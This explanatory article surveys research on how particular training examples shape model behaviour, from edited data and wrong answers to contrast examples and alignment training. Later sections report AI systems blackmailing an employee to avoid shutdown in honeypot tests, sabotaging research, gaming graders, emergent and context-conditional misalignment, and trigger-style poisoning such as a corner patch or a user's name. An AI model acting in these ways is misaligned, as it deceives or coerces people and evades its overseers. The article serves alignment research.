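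Training on edited examples does not always make a model neglect the unedited features. In a second task, where the model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, Joshi and He swapped 683 of the 9,427 training examples for edited ones. When the edits replaced words, accuracy rose by 2 to 12 points on all five types of edit they tested. When the edits changed negation, accuracy rose by 10 points on negation but fell by 2 or 3 on replaced words and phrases. This experiment kept nearly all of the ordinary data, which may have stopped the model from neglecting the other features.

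Accuracy on sentence pairs from a different source also rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edited data was less useful. It beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because editors kept making the same few changes. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it, but RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a large edited set was no better than an ordinary set of the same size.

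Edited data can also strengthen a shortcut. A model can often guess that a sentence containing "not" contradicts the one before it, and a larger share of such sentences were contradictions in the edited data. On pairs where the second sentence contained a negation but did not contradict the first, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. To avoid this, developers could ask some editors to add a negation without creating a contradiction.

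### Pictures that belong to no category

A classifier that can only answer "cow" or "camel" has no correct answer for a picture of an empty beach. A developer can still train on the picture by giving it a uniform label, which assigns the same probability to every category, here 50% cow and 50% camel. Although the label contains no information about either animal, training on it can teach the model to ignore the beach when it classifies other pictures.

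In the toy classifier of cows and camels, an empty beach has a shape number of 0, so its score comes entirely from the background. A uniform label requires a score of 0, so training on this example reduces the weight on background and doesn't change the weight on shape. If training also includes ordinary pictures, the weight on shape keeps growing and the weight on background shrinks toward zero. The model then learns to classify a cow on sand correctly without having seen one.

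Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried this with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Half of each training batch was unrelated pictures with uniform labels. The networks trained with the same total batch size and number of updates as those trained without them.

| Unrelated pictures | Accuracy with 2,500 ordinary pictures | Accuracy with all ordinary pictures |
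|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% |
| Characters from *The Simpsons* | 70.1% | 94.4% |
| Assorted small photographs | 72.5% | 95.2% |

Even pictures of cartoon characters helped the network recognise animals and vehicles when it had few ordinary pictures to train on. They were redundant with the full training set, where they made no practical difference to in-distribution accuracy.

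Lee and colleagues also used images with uniform labels in adversarial training, where a model learns from pictures with small, deliberate changes. Adding the cartoon characters raised accuracy under one kind of attack from 50.4% to 53.9%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell from 87.5% to 86.8%. Adding the assorted photographs raised accuracy under a stronger set of attacks by less than 2 points. These tests don't show whether the method would help with a natural shift such as a change of background.

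The choice of unrelated pictures matters because they need to share misleading features with the ordinary ones. In a task with only 100 ordinary pictures at low resolution, adding one collection lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 36.2%, while adding another raised it to 42.2%. Lee and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether a particular collection will help. A uniform label also doesn't teach a model to answer "neither"; the developer would have to add another category for that.

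### Wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of right and wrong answers separately. They trained one copy of a language model on questions with correct answers and another copy on questions with incorrect ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option as

log(probability under the first copy) − log(probability under the second copy)

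and chose the highest. An option therefore loses points if the copy trained on wrong answers finds it likely. In practice, the two copies shared one base model and differed only in a small set of added parameters.

The base model, Mistral-7B, got 60% of a set of school science questions right. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding wrong answers to the training raised it to 81%. Most of the gain from wrong answers came between 64 and 128 of them, when accuracy rose by nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Using the untrained base model in place of the copy trained on correct answers gave similar results.

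Plausible wrong answers worked best. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt, "salt water" was more useful than a wrong answer from another science question. Even random text from another test, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers had hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, which helps explain why training on them was so useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to mathematical and other reasoning by training a separate model to produce plausible but incorrect solutions.

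A hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for a thousand other science questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped bring it out. But they tested the model on new questions from the same benchmarks, so the gains were in-distribution. The examples were also far from redundant, since they improved accuracy. On a second benchmark, which asks for the right ending to a short text, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. Its wrong endings are machine-written, so part of that gain could come from recognising their style. The combined model can't easily write its own answers.

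In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that training models on mathematics solutions with wrong final answers improved their performance on other subjects. They had one language model write step-by-step solutions and sorted these by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained other models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to imitate equal-sized sets of either correct or incorrect solutions. They did not mark the incorrect solutions as wrong or penalise them.

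| Model | Mathematics, trained on correct solutions | Mathematics, trained on incorrect solutions | General reasoning, trained on correct solutions | General reasoning, trained on incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

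Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on incorrect solutions instead of correct ones made no difference in mathematics but raised its general reasoning score by almost 15 points. A developer who tested the models only on mathematics would see no reason to keep the incorrect solutions. Models trained on both kinds scored within about a point of those trained only on incorrect solutions in general reasoning, so developers can keep the correct solutions too.

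The effect was much weaker in the other direction. Tian and colleagues trained models on solutions to general-knowledge questions and tested them on mathematics. The three smallest models scored 3 to 4 points higher when trained on incorrect solutions than on correct ones, but the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models showed no gain.

Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. Incorrect solutions often contain many valid steps, and there are more ways for a solution to be wrong than right, so a model trained on them is less likely to overfit to a single pattern. The models' loss fell more slowly on incorrect solutions, which fits this account. But an automatic classification placed 71% of the incorrect mathematics solutions in a category called "evaluation system". If that refers to problems with the marking, many of those solutions may have contained sound reasoning. The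 experiment is better evidence for keeping some solutions with wrong final answers than for teaching models bad reasoning.

### Documents about AI systems that behave badly

Training text also describes wrong behaviour, including stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people. A model might learn from these texts that AI systems are expected to deceive, and do so itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

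In each test question, the model had to choose between a good and a bad action. One set of questions came from articles about AI, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. A second set came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of bad choices.

| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
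| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The large effect of documents about good behaviour carried over to the textbook questions, but the small effect of documents about bad behaviour did not. Both sets used the same multiple-choice format, so the textbook questions were still fairly close to the documents.

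The order changed after Tice and colleagues trained the models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model trained on text about bad behaviour now made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about good behaviour still made the fewest. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

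In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI added the documents in midtraining, a stage between the original training on text and the later training on tasks. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), another was trained on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. They scored about equally on science and programming tests, so the documents were redundant by those measures.

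As expected, the model trained on text about good behaviour did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and the one trained on text about bad behaviour did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the questions with matching documents.

On tests less similar to the documents, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour no longer had a consistent effect. On seven chat tests, including ones for deception and blackmail, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the model that was not. They differed from each other on only two of these tests. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did better on the blackmail test, but the other did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by solving programming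 problems that were impossible without cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI has no good explanation for why documents about bad behaviour sometimes led to better results. Any discussion of bad behaviour may make alignment failures more salient, so the model later learns good behaviour more efficiently. The documents may instead have made the models better at recognising tests, in which case the higher scores would not mean better behaviour in use. Each version was trained only once, so some differences may also be due to chance.

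In both experiments, the documents clearly affected answers to similar multiple-choice questions, and later training could reverse the expected harm from documents about bad behaviour. The experiments differ on whether good examples have a lasting advantage. Tice and colleagues measured this with questions close to the documents, while OpenAI also used conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI may have used too few documents, and it did not try other kinds, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow. Its experiment is therefore evidence only against using these particular stories to teach good conduct. Anthropic has used different documents for that purpose.

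### Statements that something is false or forbidden

Stating that a training example is bad may not make it safe, because language models often handle such statements poorly, even in a short prompt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question was negated, for instance by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that telling a model not to use a word can make that word more likely. Both papers deal mainly with instructions in a prompt rather than with what a model retains from training.

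In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling the model afterwards that it had been trained on something false reduced its belief only slightly. Labelling the training documents as false weakened the belief only for the most blatantly false claims.

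A likely reason is that these models are trained to predict each word from the words before it. If a line at the top of an article about baking at 450°F calls the article false, a careful reader will draw a different conclusion, but almost all the words the model has to predict stay the same, and so does most of the training signal.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts that contradict what it already knows can make it misaligned. One dataset told the model to answer according to a false outcome and never admit that it was false. Another described a coherent world in which the outcome had happened. Both induced misalignment, but to different degrees. Developers who add false answers as negative examples should therefore make sure that training penalises those answers or uses them for contrast, and does not teach the model to give them.

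A model can also learn to obey a prohibition without being able to state it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model trained on 900 recipes that avoided five banned ingredients complied 90% of the time. When asked to list the banned ingredients, it named an average of 0.16 of the five. Adding 20 examples that listed all five did not change this average and lowered compliance to 78%. The 20 examples used only five differently worded questions and one answer, so a larger and more varied set might have worked.

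Conversely, a model can state a rule but not follow it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. Later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models followed those five reliably. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses instead of demonstrating them.

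A few contrary demonstrations could also outweigh many documents. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used 8,192 training examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

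Tying bad behaviour to a particular context has worked better than calling something false, though not reliably. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behaved badly only when a marker was present. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations with risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in each prompt. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents. The rates of other misaligned behaviour were 17% and 41%.

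The separation was incomplete. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the marker, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, which needed no extra documents, gave less risky advice and about the same amount of other misbehaviour. The researchers added a prompt during fine-tuning that told the model to give harmful advice, then left the prompt out afterwards.

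## Ordinary examples that change what other examples teach

Some training examples have little effect until a particular other example is added to the training set, just as a near-duplicate is redundant only while its copy remains there. The added example may be an ordinary, correctly labelled one that nobody would think to check.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both kinds of dependence. Let z₁ be 1 if a first example, or group of examples, is in the training set and 0 if not, and define z₂ the same way for a second. The model's score on a question is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ if it can answer after seeing either one, and z₁z₂ if it needs both.

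Many methods for valuing data give each example a fixed score and add the scores up, so they can't distinguish substitutes from partners. Over the four possible training sets, the best-fitting fixed score is 0.5 for each example in both cases. But removing one example from the full set loses none of the benefit if the two are substitutes and all of it if they are partners.

How much some examples change the effect of others depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues built a reasoning task with strong dependencies among 24 groups of training examples and observed the results of about a thousand of the 16.8 million possible combinations. A method that allowed for dependencies predicted the results of other combinations with 89% less error than a method that gave each group a fixed score. The gap was much smaller when they fine-tuned on factual associations, where the first method explained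 67% of the variation and fixed scores explained 58%. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports both kinds of dependence in CIFAR-10, including pictures from different classes that had more effect together than separately.

### Archaic bird names

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a harmless case in which ordinary examples greatly increased the effect of unusual ones. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on requests to name a bird. When the request came from a user called Michael, the training answer was one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". They then asked the models ten questions unrelated to naming birds, such as how many states the US has. Another language model judged whether each answer took on a 19th-century persona.

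With 600 archaic examples alone, the persona appeared in at most 10% of answers to Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added contrast examples, which are ordinary, correctly labelled examples that resemble another group of examples but lack one of that group's features. These were the same requests from users called James or Alice, answered with names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". Adding up to 1,000 of these made no clear difference. With 20,000, the persona appeared in 71.9% of Qwen's answers to Michael and 77.3% of Gemma's, but in at most about 6% of answers to James and Alice.

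The archaic examples alone fit two rules, "answer bird requests in an old-fashioned way" and "answer Michael in an old-fashioned way". The contrast examples contradict the first rule and leave the second, which is the only one that applies to a question about the number of states. A language model shouldn't need 20,000 examples to learn the names of common birds, so each contrast example would have looked uninformative by itself.

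More examples also meant more training steps. In a control with Gemma, Clarke and colleagues kept the total number of examples and steps the same but included only 100 archaic names. The persona rate was 7.7%, so long training on mostly ordinary names was not enough. The control didn't test longer training on the 600 archaic examples alone. In a similar experiment, where the trait was answering Michael in German, they did train longer on the unusual examples alone, and the rate stayed at zero.

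The persona rates are probably too high, because the judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a related set of Gemma runs that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Most of the others contained archaic fragments. If the same share applied to the 77.3%, the true rate would be about 43%. The fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between the names is not in doubt.

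Replacing most of the ordinary examples with archaic ones sharply reduced the effect. In training sets of 5,000 examples, Qwen's average persona rate was between 39% and 61% when 2–15% of the examples were archaic, but under 5% when 60% or more were. A developer who tested the archaic examples by training a model on them alone would have concluded that they were harmless.

The contrast examples had to resemble the archaic ones. The first three rows below come from training sets with 200 archaic and 4,800 ordinary examples, and the last row comes from separate runs of several sizes.

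| Ordinary examples | Persona rate for Michael, Qwen3-8B | Persona rate for Michael, Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Names from Audubon's book still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| General instructions and questions | At most 0.5% | At most 0.5% |

### A patch in the corner of a digit

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it to about 97% accuracy, then fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. They tested whether the patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, although no training picture of those digits had both the patch and the wrong label.

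| Added to the fine-tuning data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network called 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s | 6.2% |

All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the rise. The patch had more effect when the 9,000 clean digits were added, even though the network then saw each mislabelled, patched picture only about eight times, compared with about 38 times when nothing was added.

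The clean examples had a different effect on the digits 0 to 4. Without them, the network called nearly all patched 0s to 4s a 7, as well as 83.5% of unpatched ones. Adding the clean examples corrected the errors on unpatched 0s to 4s but not on patched ones, and it spread the wrong answer to patched pictures of the other digits. The clean examples were not redundant, since the network needed them to classify unpatched 0s to 4s correctly, but a test on unpatched digits would have shown only this improvement.

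### A formula for contrast examples

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a ridge regression, like the one used to show how edge cases separate two features. Suppose the trait has a strength of 1 in the archaic examples. The model can attribute a part t to the task of naming birds and a part m to the name Michael, which leaves 1 − t − m unexplained.

Leaving part of the trait unexplained causes an error on every archaic example. Attributing any of it to the task causes an error on every contrast example, because those contain the task but not the trait. Finally, a penalty keeps the model close to what it was before fine-tuning. Leaving out random noise, the regression minimises

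n_p(1 − t − m)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·m²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_p | Number of examples with both the name and the trait |
| n_c | Number of contrast examples |
| q | How closely the contrast examples match the others, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same requests without the name) |
| a | Penalty on attributing the trait to the task, expressed as a number of examples |
| c | Penalty on attributing the trait to the name, expressed as a number of examples |

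The penalty a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole request and the form of the answer, while the name is a single word, so the model has to change less to link the trait to the task than to the name.

Collecting the terms in t² gives (a + q·n_c)t², so the contrast examples act as an extra penalty on attributing the trait to the task. At the minimum, the unexplained part, the task's part and the name's part are in the proportions 1/n_p, 1/(a + q·n_c) and 1/c. They add up to 1, so the name's part is

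L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the bird-naming task, so L is the share of the trait that should appear in the answer. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, the trait divides as follows:

| Contrast examples (n_c) | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the name (L) | Unexplained |
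|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without contrast examples, even 500,000 unusual examples would leave L at 0.03. Less similar contrast examples help less. If q were 0.1, 5,000 of them would raise L to only 0.25. The developer also needs enough unusual examples. With 100 of them, L can't exceed 0.06, however many contrast examples the developer adds. If the total number of examples is fixed, L is highest at an intermediate mixture, as in the bird experiment.

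These numbers are illustrations and not predictions of the persona rate. Clarke and colleagues assume only that the rate rises with L.

The researchers also looked for the predicted pattern inside two models from the German experiment, measuring how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal activity in the direction that an instruction to answer in German would shift it. In a model trained on 100,000 unusual examples alone, the shift was small and appeared with every name (100 units for Michael and 51 for other names). In a model trained on 5,000 of those examples and 100,000 contrast examples, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while the change for other names was almost unrelated to German. This agrees with the idea that contrast examples lead a model to associate the trait with the name instead of the task, although the evidence comes from only two models.

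The formula fails in several cases. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 unusual examples and no contrast examples, although the formula gives an L near zero in that case. The formula also implies that more examples of both kinds should always raise L, but in another experiment the rate was 70% with 4,743 unusual and 95,257 contrast examples and 26% with 150,000 of each.

Training in small batches also matters, but the formula doesn't include it. When the digit classifier had only 50 mislabelled pictures, increasing the clean digits from 5,000 to 9,000 lowered the rate from 13.0% to 9.3%, perhaps because most batches then contained no mislabelled picture. The training algorithm mattered too. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW, Qwen showed the persona about equally often for Michael (8.8%) and for other names (10.1%), though Clarke and colleagues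 can't rule out that it was trained too little in those runs.

### Harmful recipes among ordinary ones

Contrast examples can also confine a behaviour to certain contexts when the model would otherwise show it everywhere. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix in benign data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this can stop the misbehaviour on standard tests but leave it in contexts that resemble the bad data.

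In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on collections of recipes. The fish and seafood recipes, which made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each collection, contained a dangerous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The researchers then asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to three of these pairs from GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the collection with 20% harmful recipes.

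| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly, in general or in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party or a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored, with or without a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test. The rates are low, and Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, so 1.4% may be only one or two answers. But the sea-related versions generally had higher rates across the mixtures, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which misbehaved on some ordinary questions even with 10% harmful recipes.

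The safe recipes contradict the rule "all recipes should be harmful", but none of them were fish recipes, so nothing in the training data contradicts "fish recipes should be harmful". The experiment also had no model trained on the harmful recipes alone, so it can't show whether the safe recipes raised or lowered the rate on sea-related questions.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which differ from the code in subject and format. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rates were much higher when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format.

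| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore made little difference in that context.

### Did the benign data help?

Judging by overall rates, adding benign data probably reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding. In their own tests, with 80% benign data, the rates were under 0.4% and about 22%. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

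How much the benign data helps overall depends on how often users' prompts resemble the bad data. If one prompt in 20 does, these figures imply that the overall rate falls from about 22% to 1.5%. For a coding assistant where half of the prompts do, it falls from about 43% to 11%, which is still too high.

However, the remaining misbehaviour is harder to find. In a standard test with 800 answers, a rate of 20% produces about 160 misaligned answers, which no developer would miss, but a rate of 0.4% produces only about three. A developer who overlooks those three might release a model that misbehaves in a fifth of its answers in a context the test did not include. Dubiński and colleagues accept that mixing may still be beneficial, provided that developers know about this risk.

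Training on benign data afterwards also helped. After 10,000 benign conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like format. That was about ten times its rate on standard questions but far below the rates for the mixtures.

In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, benign data made a model more misaligned in one context. A model fine-tuned only on examples of gaming a task's grading gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the instructions used in training. When examples of good behaviour under different instructions replaced four-fifths of the data, the rate under the original instructions rose to 15.7%. Under ordinary instructions, it was 4.5%, close to the untrained model's rate. The total number of examples and training steps stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase.

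The two results differ in what the bad examples do on their own. If they already make a model misbehave widely, benign data mostly confines the misbehaviour, whereas if they have little effect on their own, similar benign data can cause it to appear. An audit of the bad examples alone would catch the first case but could miss the second.

### Labelled edge cases that become exceptions

Contrast examples have the same effect when the behaviour is one that developers want. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, and writes edge cases to teach this. The edge cases are all long, formal scenarios, while the ordinary training data consists of short chats about reversible actions.

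| | Long, formal scenario | Short chat |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Asks for confirmation (the edge cases) | No examples |
| Reversible action | No examples | Goes ahead (the ordinary data) |

As with the forks on blue cloth, the data fit two rules, "ask before irreversible actions" and "ask in long, formal scenarios". If the model learns the second rule, the edge cases will have taught it to make an exception only when it recognises a long, formal scenario, and it may delete a user's files without asking in a short chat.

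Contrast examples can prevent this. Formal scenarios in which the action is reversible and the assistant goes ahead would contradict the second rule. In the formula, the formal style now takes the place of the bird-naming task and the irreversible action takes the place of the name, so the developer wants a high L. The contrast examples can't replace the edge cases, though. With the same illustrative constants, L could reach 0.77 with 5,000 edge cases but only 0.25 with 500. Short chats in which the action is irreversible and the assistant asks first would fill the other gap in the table.

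Ordinary data can also weaken the intended rule. If the assistant deletes files without asking in a few of the short chats, those chats contradict the rule and support the exception. Each of them might look unremarkable to a reviewer who didn't have the edge cases in mind.

Accidental links of this kind occur in real systems. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many datasets, each aimed at one behaviour and often with its own format. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to associate these incidental formats with the behaviour, and so reject true facts when a question comes in a particular form. They found such unintended behaviour in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that if even an arbitrary fixed prompt accompanies a trait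 throughout training, the trait may not appear without it.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues report the most direct test of a remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained models on data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French answers in all capitals. They used a fixed prompt to ask for the unwanted trait, so that the model would link the capitals to the request. But prompts that only resembled that prompt still brought out the capitals, and the model used less French without the prompt.

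Dymkiewicz and colleagues then took a small set of clean examples, in French without the capitals, and gave them other prompts. These examples were 5% of the data, but repetition raised their share of training to 25%. On average across five pairs of traits, the unwanted trait under other prompts fell to about the level of models trained only on clean data, and more of the wanted trait remained. Using a single neutral prompt for all the clean examples reduced the unwanted trait only modestly. Using four kinds of prompt worked better, including on kinds of prompt that were absent from training.

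Repeating the clean examples helped suppress the unwanted trait but did not reliably strengthen the wanted one, which took a larger number of different examples. Mistakenly putting clean examples under the fixed prompt did little harm, but mistakenly treating contaminated examples as clean soon brought the unwanted trait back.

This suggests varying the format of both the edge cases and their contrast examples. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing templates and tags that reveal which source an example came from, but they have not tested this. Whichever method developers use, they need to test the edge cases mixed with the rest of the training data.

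## Extra examples in the alignment training of language models

Nobody can write a training example for every situation an assistant will meet. So in 2025 and 2026, several groups added examples to the alignment training of language models and tested the models on situations very different from those examples. The examples most similar to the test situations did not always help the most.

### A dilemma with a harmful way out

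A honeypot is a fictional dilemma that offers a model a harmful way to reach its goal. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail Kyle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. Other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

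Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would prevent this. They blame the misconduct of Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly on alignment training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools such as email. They say that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about treacherous machines.

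The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Another model removed the transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on three honeypots after this and later attempts.

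| Added training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about values | About 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites users' messages | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites responses | 19% |

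Ten thousand examples of correct conduct in nearly the same situation thus removed only about a third of the misconduct. A likely reason is that the transcripts contained little new information for the model. If Claude would have written most of these responses anyway, they resemble labels that a learner could already predict.

To get better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model saw the resulting responses but not the instruction. The assistant refused the harmful option in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it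 spent more effort on its ethical obligations. Training on the new set cut misconduct to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the difference.

### Advice to people facing a dilemma

In the most efficient training set, a user asked for advice about a situation in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would serve a reasonable goal. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a percentage, asks what caused an earlier accident with such a system, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. It has no tools in this conversation and nothing to gain from how it answers.

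Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the honeypots lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures from such assessments. A developer who trains this way may therefore be left with most of the misconduct and no longer be able to detect it with the honeypots.

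Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. This fits the guess in *Broadening the training set for alignment* that Sonnet 4.5's extra examples were too similar in form.

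The last two rows of the table show the effect of leaving out one step of the procedure. Claude drafted each user's message, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and act. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Leaving out the revision of the user's message made no clear difference, but leaving out the final rewrite of the answer raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%, close to the rate with no added data. The questions were the same with or without that rewrite, so training on questions about difficult situations helped little unless the answers were also very good.

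These experiments measured how small and mid-sized Claude models behaved in a few kinds of dilemma. They do not establish whether the advice was redundant for the models' ordinary work.

### Documents that explain the demonstrations

A demonstration shows a model what to do but often not why. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things, or they could reflect no general value.

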